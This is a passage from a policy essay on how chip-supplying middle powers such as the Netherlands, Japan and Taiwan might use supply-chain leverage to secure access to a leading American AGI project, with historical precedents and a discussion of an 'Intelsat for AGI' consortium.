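Tom Davidson bases a plan on that American fear in a 2026 post for Forethought's newsletter. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, but thinks it unclear whether the United States or China would win the industrial contest that followed. He therefore argues that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European democracies should help the United States and insist in return on getting frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

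Their bargaining power depends on what they would do if the United States refused. Davidson sees siding with China as their only real alternative. If China would share its AI and the United States wouldn't, he asks, why should these countries keep sending chips to the United States? Their threat would then be to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what politicians will now discuss, but thinks that could change as governments come to understand what AI can do.

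An embargo would weaken the leader, and selling the withheld products to China would also strengthen the leader's main rival and soften the loss of American customers. How quickly this would work depends on the product. South Korean memory could go into Chinese AI chips fairly soon. TSMC would need months to prepare production of a Chinese design, because it makes processors to its customers' designs and couldn't simply sell Nvidia's chips to China. EUV machines would take longer still to have an effect, since Chinese factories have no experience using them in production.

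A democracy that carried out this threat might regret it, because it would then depend on China for AI, and China could withdraw access as easily as the United States could. An American government might also doubt that Japan or Taiwan would help China, the country they most fear. The threat is more believable from a country further away, such as the Netherlands, though Dutch voters might also object.

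Davidson suggests several ways to secure access to AI without making threats. Middle powers could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in AI companies when they list on the stock market, support American foreign policy, and use so much AI that cutting them off would cost the companies a lot of money. He hopes that access might be enough to keep these countries economically important, because AI also needs factories, physical labour and expertise, much of it outside the United States.

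His plan asks for access rather than the weights, and the leader could end that access once it no longer needed the chips. Davidson's answer is a kill switch that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke a "chips for frontier access" deal. The threat would still work after chip deliveries no longer mattered. But the United States would have to give foreign governments that power over its most valuable infrastructure, and Davidson expects it to consider this only once everyone understands the strategic importance of AGI.

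He adds a second stage in case the first fails. Middle powers would demand that the United States build a superintelligence that refuses to help it crush other countries. He wants them to start pressing for this now, because he expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls further ahead.

MacAskill has a longer list of pressures in his paper for Forethought on an international AGI project. Besides withholding chips and equipment or supplying China, other countries could:

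- forbid their citizens to work on AI projects based in the United States
- close their markets to American AI products
- start a joint AGI programme of their own, as European countries did for aircraft with Airbus
- buy as many chips as they can and offer to use them only in a shared project

A ban on working for American projects might hurt them within weeks if enough researchers obeyed it. Some would probably change citizenship instead, and AI that could do their work would make them easier to replace. Closing a market would hurt a company more than a government-run project that sells nothing. Buying up chips is an alternative to an embargo that leaves the buyer with something useful if the threat fails. The buyer would need a great deal of money and would be competing with the richest companies in the world.

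### Why the supplier may be the weaker side

Casteels argues that ASML gives Europe much less power than its monopoly suggests. ASML sells almost entirely to Asia and the United States, and TSMC is its largest customer. Less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe. If the Dutch government stopped exports to the United States and its partners, European chipmakers couldn't buy enough machines to keep ASML going.

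The American light source is an even more immediate problem. If the Dutch withheld machines and the United States responded by withholding light sources, ASML could complete only the machines for which it already had the parts. On the numbers used earlier, the leading project would lose nothing in the first year, while ASML might have to stop production within months.

Washington would also hurt itself, since the world would have no new EUV machines. But if the Dutch had already cut off the United States and Taiwan, Washington would have few machines left to lose. It could also retaliate in other ways. Van der Lugt writes that the US government brought even its support for Ukraine into the 2023 negotiations over sales to China. Schaefer quotes Julia Hess of the research organisation Interface, who expects further Dutch export controls to be difficult and potentially costly because of possible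 retaliation.

The United States can also use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a legal power the Netherlands can't match, to control goods made in other countries if they rely on American technology or software. A Dutch company then needs an American licence as well as a Dutch one to ship China a chipmaking machine covered by the rule. If it ships without a licence, it risks penalties and losing its supply of American parts.

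Under a separate rule, Washington normally claimed control over a foreign product only if at least 25% of its content was American, according to van der Lugt. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold to zero for some ASML machines. The Dutch had agreed four months earlier to restrict their most advanced DUV machines. The change extended American control to older models that the Dutch had decided not to restrict.

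These rules work better against one half of Davidson's plan than the other, because they can forbid ASML to sell to China but can't require it to sell to the United States. A Dutch government that withheld machines would break no American export control. It would still face retaliation, but Washington would have to choose to retaliate and accept the consequences.

Some people think the dependence gives Europe power. Casteels discusses an argument by Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, that Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced lithography from China, and that Europe can use this need as leverage. He accepts the reasoning but objects that the leverage belongs to the Netherlands, because EU law leaves export controls to national governments. Washington prefers to deal with those governments one at a time. Van der Lugt calls ASML's technology Europe's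 main leverage for obtaining the semiconductor technology it lacks, and complains that the largest EU members hoped to use it to get help with their car industries.

A Dutch threat to withhold chipmaking machines would be much stronger if AI advanced slowly and the contest lasted a decade than if it lasted months, provided that ASML and the Dutch government could survive the retaliation for that long. The United States could not replace ASML for many years, and each year without new machines would do more damage than the last.

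### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill that would give the United States more control over ASML. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to slow China's production of advanced chips. It would ban the sale and servicing of certain chipmaking machines in countries the United States considers adversaries. According to Casteels, it would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. If they didn't, the United States would extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule to any machine with even one American component or piece of software, which would cover nearly everything ASML builds.

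The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress arguing that the bill could weaken the technological advantage it was meant to protect, as The Hague Insider reports in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and sought support from other European governments. His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in early December to lobby against it. None of them publicly threatened to withhold chipmaking machines from the United States.

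This is some evidence that the Netherlands doesn't think it could win such a confrontation, but the stakes are modest. Chinese customers accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). ABC News cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of sales, or 15% to 21% of ASML's 2025 total. Morningstar added that ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere because demand is so strong. A government that expected to lose its independence might take risks that it wouldn't take over a few billion euros.

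The bill has advanced as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defence policy. In July lawmakers added three export-control measures to it over Beijing's objections, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The House passed its version on 22 July. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the chip measures to the final bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

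The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill contains three chip measures and that the House could vote on it within days. *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper 부산일보, reports that the new controls on chipmaking equipment exempt foreign companies' existing factories in China. This exemption helps Samsung and SK Hynix. The bill was still awaiting a vote on 9 December.

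If the bill becomes law in its April form, the Netherlands will have less to offer China and therefore less to threaten the United States with. The bill might also give ASML and its customers a reason to design American parts out of their machines. Replacing something as complicated as an EUV light source would take years, but once the machines had no American parts, much of the Foreign Direct Product Rule would no longer apply to them.

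### An ultimatum over ASML

*Europe 2031* describes a scenario in which the United States presses the Netherlands in 2028 to stop exporting older DUV machines to China. Other EU members offer little support, and the Netherlands gives way without getting anything in return. In 2029 the United States starts rationing access to frontier AI by country. The EU considers using its strongest trade measure to get better treatment, but too few governments vote for it.

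By 2031 ASML is Europe's only remaining source of leverage. The White House sees Europe drifting towards China, decides it needs direct control of the company and issues an ultimatum. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or decline in isolation. Europe's hold over chipmaking equipment was supposed to restrain the United States as the AGI leader, but it has given the United States a reason to coerce Europe first.

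The scenario is fictional and depends on many things going wrong. A critique in the Substack newsletter frederike lists some of its assumptions: that AI spreads through the economy within years, that the best models keep a lasting lead, and that countries without them fall badly behind. The critique also points out that Europe could spend enormous sums and deepen its dependence on American companies to prevent a future that never arrives.

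An American takeover of ASML might also achieve less than the White House hoped. ASML has some 44,000 staff in more than 60 locations, and thousands of suppliers. If Dutch engineers resigned and Germany stopped sending mirrors, the company couldn't build its machines. The United States would need Dutch and German cooperation, which Schelling says brute force can't provide. It could perhaps obtain that cooperation with money or further threats, but Europe would have more bargaining power after a seizure than the scenario suggests.

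### Acting together

Most of these weaknesses are worse for a government that acts alone. *Europe 2031* recommends that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and use their positions in the supply chain to secure access to frontier AI. Several governments that control chokepoints already belong to American-led arrangements such as Pax Silica, so they would be organising against the United States while also being its partners.

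A chip coalition would be less vulnerable to cheating than an oil cartel. If one oil producer cheats and sells more, the buyer needs less from the others. But if the Netherlands stopped supplying lithography machines to every factory that served the leader, Japan couldn't undo the damage by selling more photoresist, because photoresist can't replace a lithography machine. The coalition would have a cartel's usual problem only where several countries make the same thing, as with memory. Adding members would mainly help by spreading the retaliation and making it harder for Washington to offer one of them a private deal.

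The *frederike* critique argues that the United States could break up the coalition that *Europe 2031* proposes. The members would all be trying to build data centres and would compete for the same limited supply of chips, capital and energy, so the United States could promise chips or AI access to whichever member left first. The critique also doubts any guarantee of access that would hold only as long as keeping it had no downside for Washington.

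A proposed agreement among middle powers tries to solve this problem with penalties set in advance. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and imports of AI services from them. If a country did dangerous AI research outside an agreed system of verification, every member would impose the same penalty at the same time. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

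If penalties were automatic, the leader would know what to expect, and no member would have to act first and face retaliation alone. Automatic penalties, like the burnt bridge in Schelling's example, would also make it harder for a member to back down.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This threshold is meant to let countries sign early without provoking a superpower while they are still too weak to do it serious harm. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea together have about a quarter of world output but less than a tenth of its people, so they would meet only the output requirement. India could make up the difference in population. It would also add a large market and a lot of AI talent, but it controls none of the chokepoints in the table.

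A different threshold would apply to a coalition that relied on chips. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have only a few per cent of the world's population, but they could stop nearly all production of advanced AI chips. They might agree faster than a group large enough to pass the 20% tests, but they would also be more exposed to retaliation because fewer governments would share it.

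The agreement's proponents concede that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, because a government that expected total victory within a year might accept almost any temporary loss. The proponents therefore want the coalition to form early, when ordinary economic pressure might still be enough.

Their aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, whereas the threats Davidson and MacAskill describe are meant to get other countries access to the leader's AI or a part in its project. Under the proposed agreement, a leader that offered to hand over its weights would still face penalties for continuing dangerous research. A coalition that wanted the weights could use the same joint penalties and early start, but it would need to lift the penalties in return for the weights. Its members would also have to agree in advance which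 of them would receive a copy.

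## What past supply threats achieved

No government has yet cut off an AI project's supplies to get its model, but several have used supplies as leverage in other disputes. The closest precedent is Britain's effort in the 1940s to learn American atomic secrets while it held a claim on uranium the Americans needed. Four disputes since 2019 have involved chips, the materials that go into them or the machines that make them.

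### Uranium for atomic secrets

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in working out how to build an atomic bomb, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. The British were slow to answer. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them and were restricting what they shared. Britain retaliated by sending no more scientists, which slowed some of the American work, and the Americans then stopped sharing information altogether.

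Churchill appealed to Roosevelt directly, and in August 1943 they signed the secret Quebec Agreement. The two countries agreed to pool their work and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Under a later wartime decision, all the uranium they bought jointly went to the United States. This left Britain with no reserve of its own, as its officials complained in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*.

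The sharing ended soon after the war. In November 1945 President Truman promised Britain and Canada "full and effective cooperation" in writing. When Britain asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that he had meant only basic science, according to a history by Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, titled *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Congress, which didn't know about the wartime agreements, then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended technical cooperation even with allies. Prime Minister Attlee complained that the Americans would cooperate on raw materials, where they gained most, but not in the areas where Britain stood to gain most.

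Those raw materials gave Britain some leverage. In July 1946 the two governments agreed to split new ore equally. Britain had no large reactors yet, so its stockpile grew to about 3,200 tons by late 1947, while the American programme ran short. The Americans reopened talks 16 months after the split began, mainly to get this ore, though they also wanted to end Britain's say over the bomb.

Britain was in a financial crisis, however, and Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Defense Secretary James Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Senator Arthur Vandenberg saying that he would have to propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed. The State Department didn't want to tie aid to uranium. Its acting head, Robert Lovett, argued that no British government would give up such an important asset for a sum too small to solve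 its financial problems, according to the department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). But when the talks opened on 10 December, he told the British that Washington had brought them forward to keep the subject out of Congress's debate on aid, according to the department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). The British could infer from this that Congress might attach conditions to their aid.

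The British negotiators had arrived with cabinet orders not to ship any of the stockpile, but they gave way after going home halfway through the talks to consult. On 7 January 1948, four weeks after the talks began, the three governments agreed a *modus vivendi*, an informal arrangement that didn't need the Senate's approval. The United States got all of the Belgian Congo's ore for two years and most of the stockpile that Britain wasn't using. Britain lost its say over the bomb and in return got an exchange of information in nine technical areas, as far as American law allowed. Lovett told a congressional committee that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

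Lovett said the British changed their minds when he explained that nobody in the West could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. He was reporting a success to Congress, so he had little reason to dwell on the pressure. Still, the argument was strong, because Britain relied on the United States for protection against the Soviet Union and withholding ore would have weakened its ally.

The Americans had little reason to be generous once they had the ore. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948), Lovett said in July 1948 that they had achieved their aims on raw materials "most handsomely", and he and his colleagues decided not to propose any new areas of exchange themselves. Arneson adds that in practice the United States shared less than Britain wanted. Britain had given up its ore on a fixed schedule, but the information it received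 depended on later American decisions.

Britain's position improved for a while in 1949, because the ore arrangement was about to expire. The State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949) gives the coming expiry as a reason to hold new talks soon. That year the United States offered to make American-built bombs available to Britain if it cut back its own programme. The Spectator (1949) called the story that Britain was trading Congo uranium for help with bombs "too crude to be true", and British officials denied it, but the timing suggests that the ore helped Britain get the offer. Britain refused to depend on another country for such a weapon and offered to limit its programme instead. Several American officials and senators opposed that deal, and it collapsed after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and passed its secrets to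 the Soviet Union.

Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States changed its law and signed a broad agreement on nuclear weapons in 1958, more than eleven years after it had cut Britain off. By then Britain had knowledge of its own to trade. A British letter in the Wilson Center archive (1954) mentions a large amount of information from Britain's own research, in areas the two countries had never discussed.

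The Soviet Union, helped by stolen designs, tested an atomic bomb in 1949, three years before Britain did. Donald Maclean of the British embassy, a Soviet spy, was one of the secretaries who signed the minutes of the meeting on 10 December 1947.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: photoresist, high-purity hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning chips, and fluorinated polyimide for display screens. A licence could take up to 90 days. Samsung and SK Hynix had reason to worry, because Japanese companies made roughly 90% of the world's photoresist and fluorinated polyimide and 70% of its hydrogen fluoride.

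Japan made no formal demand, but said that South Korea's own export controls were too loose. Most observers thought the real reason was the 2018 court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. The South Korean government could hardly offer to meet a demand that Japan denied making, and it couldn't simply overrule its Supreme Court.

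The controls did not stop chip production. Korean companies had some of the materials in stock, and Japan approved its first shipment of photoresist in early August. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization, removed Japan from its list of trusted trading partners and gave notice that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence. It suspended that notice in November, after the United States objected. Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese beer and clothing.

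South Korea also spent heavily on replacing the materials. Korean companies learned to make more of the high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and by 2020 imports from Japan were less than a fifth of their 2018 level. Photoresist was harder to replace. Samsung bought some from a plant in Belgium, but that plant was partly Japanese-owned, and South Korea still got most of its photoresist from Japan.

In March 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol announced that a South Korean foundation would pay the victims without requiring money from the Japanese companies. Japan lifted the controls later that month. Yoon's plan was close to what Japan had wanted, but it took nearly four years and a new president in Seoul. Yoon also wanted Japan's help against North Korea, so he might have made the same offer even without the controls.

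### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used to make the strong magnets that carmakers and weapons makers need to keep working at high temperatures. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven of these metals. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. The two governments cut their tariffs on each other's goods in May. In June, China agreed to issue licences faster, and the United States agreed to lift restrictions it had imposed a few weeks earlier on chip-design software and other goods.

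In October China went much further. It added five more metals and claimed control over some foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with its Foreign Direct Product Rule. The new rules singled out materials for the most advanced chips and for AI with military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks after China's announcement, he and Xi Jinping agreed a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

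This is the best evidence that withholding a material can make an American government change policy quickly, but the concessions were modest. The blacklist rule was only a month old, and the United States could bring back the rule and the tariff at any time. It also kept Nvidia's most advanced AI chips off limits to China, which would have valued access to them far more.

The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended it by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The new end date is 10 January 2027. The two governments were still negotiating a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that they extended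 the truce shortly before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi.

Two weeks later China also extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China kept a separate ban on exports to American military users. An AGI project run with the Pentagon would be an obvious target for that ban. The licence requirements for the original seven metals stayed in force throughout the truce, according to Global Rift.

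China can therefore still repeat its threat, which Schelling considers useful when the other side has to keep complying. Short extensions remind American officials of this every few weeks, but they also give Washington a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company's large new magnet factory was not due to start up until 2028, so China's leverage will probably last for some time.

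### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors, which often cost a few cents each. A modern car contains hundreds of them. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block the company's decisions. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive a few days later.

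China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and it wanted the Dutch to reverse their action. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of its products to China for packaging, so the ban stopped most of its supply. On 28 October Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico. Other carmakers warned they might have to do the same.

China began to allow some exports again in early November, after the truce between Trump and Xi. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. The court's decision against the chief executive remained in force, so China got only part of what it wanted. China had started to release the chips before Karremans acted, so the outcome looks more like a gradual exchange of concessions than a surrender.

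The Dutch side could also apply pressure, since the Chinese factories needed European wafers. Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to its main Chinese plant in late October, and the plant began looking for Chinese ones. The Dutch side started planning more packaging elsewhere in Asia, and carmakers tested parts from other suppliers. Nexperia's parts were not hard to make, but a carmaker can take months to approve a replacement.

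### Greenland

Two months later, the Netherlands was in a position to make a supply threat itself. On 17 January 2026, Trump announced tariffs on the Netherlands and seven other European countries until they accepted an American purchase of Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. He had also refused to rule out taking the island by force.

European governments discussed several responses. The EU had suspended its own tariffs on €93 billion of American goods and could let them take effect in early February. It could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets it retaliate against a country that uses trade or investment to interfere with EU policy choices. The EU has never used the instrument. *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats to Greenland?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, lists tariffs,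 export restrictions, frozen assets and limits on American investment among the possible measures.

Using it could easily take six months. The European Commission has up to about four months to examine a case, and the member governments then normally have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. That decision needs a qualified majority, meaning 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can block it.

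The instrument might not apply to a dispute over model weights, because an American project that kept its weights to itself would not be forcing Europe to change any policy. The EU would have a better case if, for example, Washington restricted AI services until Europe weakened its technology laws.

Some Dutch analysts proposed restricting ASML's exports to the United States, but no government appears to have threatened to do so, at least in public. A second CSIS article, *Why Greenland Could Spur Europe's Digital Awakening*, discusses restrictions on critical exports only as something the EU might adopt later. It also describes the EU as unlikely to decide that it needs its own AGI. If the EU doesn't decide that, European leaders might not demand the weights until very late.

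On 21 January Trump ruled out force and dropped the tariffs, after talks with NATO's secretary general about the outline of a deal. Nobody had threatened to withhold ASML's machines, so they don't explain the change. The prospect of European tariffs may have helped, and so may the financial markets. CSIS notes that after Trump repeated that he wanted to own Greenland, American shares and the dollar fell and the cost of servicing American debt rose. A Danish pension fund said it would sell $100 million of US government bonds. Europeans hold about $8 trillion of American bonds and shares, so the sale mattered mainly as a sign of what others might do.

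### How a demand for the weights would differ

| Case | What the supplier could withhold | What it wanted | When it hurt | What it got | How the target adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946–48 | Uranium ore | Atomic information | Within 16 months | Nine limited areas of exchange | Found more ore |
| Japan, 2019–23 | Three chip and display materials | Probably a settlement over forced labour | Production never stopped | A settlement, after nearly four years | Made more hydrogen fluoride at home |
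| China, 2025–26 | Rare earths | Lower tariffs and looser export rules | Within about two months | Some of both, mostly temporary | Paid for new mines and factories |
| China and Nexperia, 2025 | Simple chips for cars | An end to Dutch control | Within a month | A suspended order | Looked for other suppliers |
| Europe, January 2026 | ASML machines, as a proposal only | An end to the threat to Greenland | Nobody withheld anything | Nothing that we can trace to the proposal | More interest in European technology |

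China's threats worked fastest against car factories, which use up parts every day and keep few in stock. A data centre doesn't use up its chips, so an AGI project is more like the American bomb programme, where a shortage of ore would have slowed the production of new weapons without affecting existing ones. The Americans took 16 months to return to negotiations, and an intelligence explosion could be over in that time.

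Substitutes are less of a problem for a state that controls advanced chipmaking. South Korea needed only about a year to replace most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but it still depended on Japan for photoresist when the dispute ended. An EUV machine would be harder to replace than either chemical.

Britain is the only supplier in the table that wanted a share of the leader's most valuable technology, and it got very little. One case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with governments conceding less when they have more to lose. The Dutch and American governments could reverse their concessions to China, whereas the leading project could never take back a copy of its weights.

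A weights file can be handed over all at once, whereas Britain received atomic information bit by bit, and American officials could decide each time how much to share. A state could therefore withhold its next shipment of chips until it received the whole file. It would still have the same trouble as Britain in getting whatever came afterwards, such as new versions and training methods.

The suppliers also differed in how much they depended on the United States. China could lose trade with the United States but did not rely on American protection, and it got the most from Washington. Britain relied on the United States for both aid and protection, and it gave up most of its spare ore within four weeks of talks starting. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which control the supplies that matter most for AI, are closer to Britain's position than to China's.

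None of the five cases directly tests what these governments would do if they thought they were about to lose their independence. Greenland comes closest, because an ally was threatening to take territory from Denmark. Even then, no government publicly threatened to withhold ASML's machines. But the worst of the crisis lasted only four days, and European leaders may have expected Trump to back down, so we can't tell what they would have done if he hadn't.

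## How a consortium would change the leader's exposure

A government whose exports the leading project needs could use those exports as leverage to demand a place in the project, rather than a copy of the weights. In a proposal for Forethought, MacAskill describes a project that such a government might join. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites.

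The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive information through the Five Eyes group. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because AI developers depend on products made in those countries. Other governments and large companies could buy shares later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10^27 calculations, and in return they could buy the most advanced chips.

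MacAskill is sure that many of the details in the proposal, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, are wrong. In a forum copy, he adds that he has grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all, partly because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted.

### What Intelsat was

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members paid towards the satellites and received service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the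 network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade and became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States can choose to share an important technology in which it has a large lead, but not that allies can force it to. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Hadshar, says that Washington committed to an international system before consulting any partners. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough and settled for the best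 deal they could get.

The allies have more to bargain with this time. In the 1960s the United States needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations, but it didn't need their technology. An American AGI project needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, at least until it has enough chips or a domestic industry that can make them. But AGI has much greater military uses than a telephone satellite, and American arms-export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

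### Which suppliers would stay outside

MacAskill and Hadshar say that a consortium could include the whole semiconductor supply chain, but the founding group in MacAskill's own proposal leaves out part of it, as this table shows.

| What the project needs | United States alone | The nine founders | The founders and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Photoresist and the machines that apply it | Mostly outside | Inside | Inside |
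| Wafers | Mostly outside | Mostly inside | Mostly inside |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly outside | Inside | Inside |
| Leading-edge fabrication and packaging | Mostly outside | Mostly outside | Inside |
| Packaging and testing of ordinary chips | Mostly outside | Mostly outside | Mostly outside |
| Refined gallium and rare earths | Mostly outside | Mostly outside | Mostly outside |

The table covers only the best-known steps. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish research organisation, counts more than 50 points in the chain at which one region has over 65% of the world market. According to the paper, most packaging and testing is done in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico, none of which would be a founder. The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly a stoppage at that stage can cause harm, though the chips involved were for cars.

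A consortium of the United States and eight other countries would include the suppliers of machines, materials and memory, but not Taiwan, which makes the processors. In the earlier example of an embargo, a refusal to sell new machines took more than a year to slow the leader, while a refusal to sell finished chips stopped its growth at once. The founders would therefore be well protected against the slower threats but still exposed to the fastest, a cut-off of finished chips.

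MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses in the World Trade Organization, and might get a discount in exchange for providing factories.

This gap may matter less than it appears to in the table. Taiwan has little reason to start an embargo against the founders, since it needs their protection and their equipment. The greater danger is that China might blockade the island or bomb the factories, which it could do just as easily if Taiwan were a member. A treaty would give the consortium a claim on Taiwan's chips, but it wouldn't make the factories safer and might make China angrier. Building more factories in the founding countries would help, but it would take years.

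China's refined minerals stay outside the consortium in all three versions. Elcano expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade, even if other countries build their own refineries. Governments could stockpile gallium, but they would have to do it before China cut them off. The minerals would come inside the consortium only if China joined. MacAskill would encourage China to join, though not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States wouldn't accept it as one.

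A supplier country that joined the consortium could still cut off the leader. It would have promised to keep supplying and would have a reason to keep that promise, but its factories would stay on its own territory. Britain had been a partner in the wartime bomb programme and still tried to hold back its uranium in 1947. If the Netherlands believed that the Americans were taking over the shared project, it could still stop ASML's exports. The consortium as a whole would be harder for outsiders to pressure, but the United States would remain exposed to pressure from its own partners. That exposure is an advantage for anyone who wants a check on the leading country.

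Countries outside the consortium, however, would lose potential allies. India or Brazil might now hope that Japan or the Netherlands would resist an American monopoly for their own reasons, but Japan and the Netherlands would have much less reason to resist once they owned part of the project.

### Would a bloc deter China and Russia?

MacAskill and Hadshar also expect a consortium to have more hard power than one country, which would make a war against it less appealing. The gain would probably be small, because a war with the United States is already about as unappealing as a war can be, and most of the proposed founders are US treaty allies. China could hardly bomb a data centre in Japan today without risking war with the United States. Britain would add its nuclear weapons, but they are unlikely to deter a state that American weapons don't.

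Spreading the project out could make a limited attack easier. MacAskill would put half of its data centres outside the United States. An attacker would have more sites to hit, but it could start with one in South Korea or Germany without striking the American homeland. With nine governments involved, spies would also have more places to look. MacAskill lists weaker information security as a disadvantage of having more participants, and Donald Maclean's spying on the atomic talks is an example.

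A consortium would have fewer adversaries, but this largely repeats the point about supply. The Netherlands and Japan were never going to threaten the United States with war, so their membership removes possible embargoes but hardly any possible attacks. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Britain would be founders. China and Russia, the most likely to threaten force, would be outside, as would France unless it bought shares later.

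How would China react? In the middle stage of the earlier example, domination would cost the threatening state 1,000, while acting would cost it 200 and have a 60% chance of success. Acting is then worthwhile if that state thinks domination is more than about 33% likely, since

200 / (0.6 × 1,000) ≈ 0.33

Suppose that a consortium's extra strength raises the cost of acting to 250 and lowers the chance of success to 50%. The threshold rises to

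250 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.5

If the Chinese government thought domination 40% likely in either case, it would attack the American project but not the consortium. If forming the consortium raised that estimate to 60%, it would attack the consortium too. The consortium's extra strength therefore helps only if it deters China at least as much as it alarms China.

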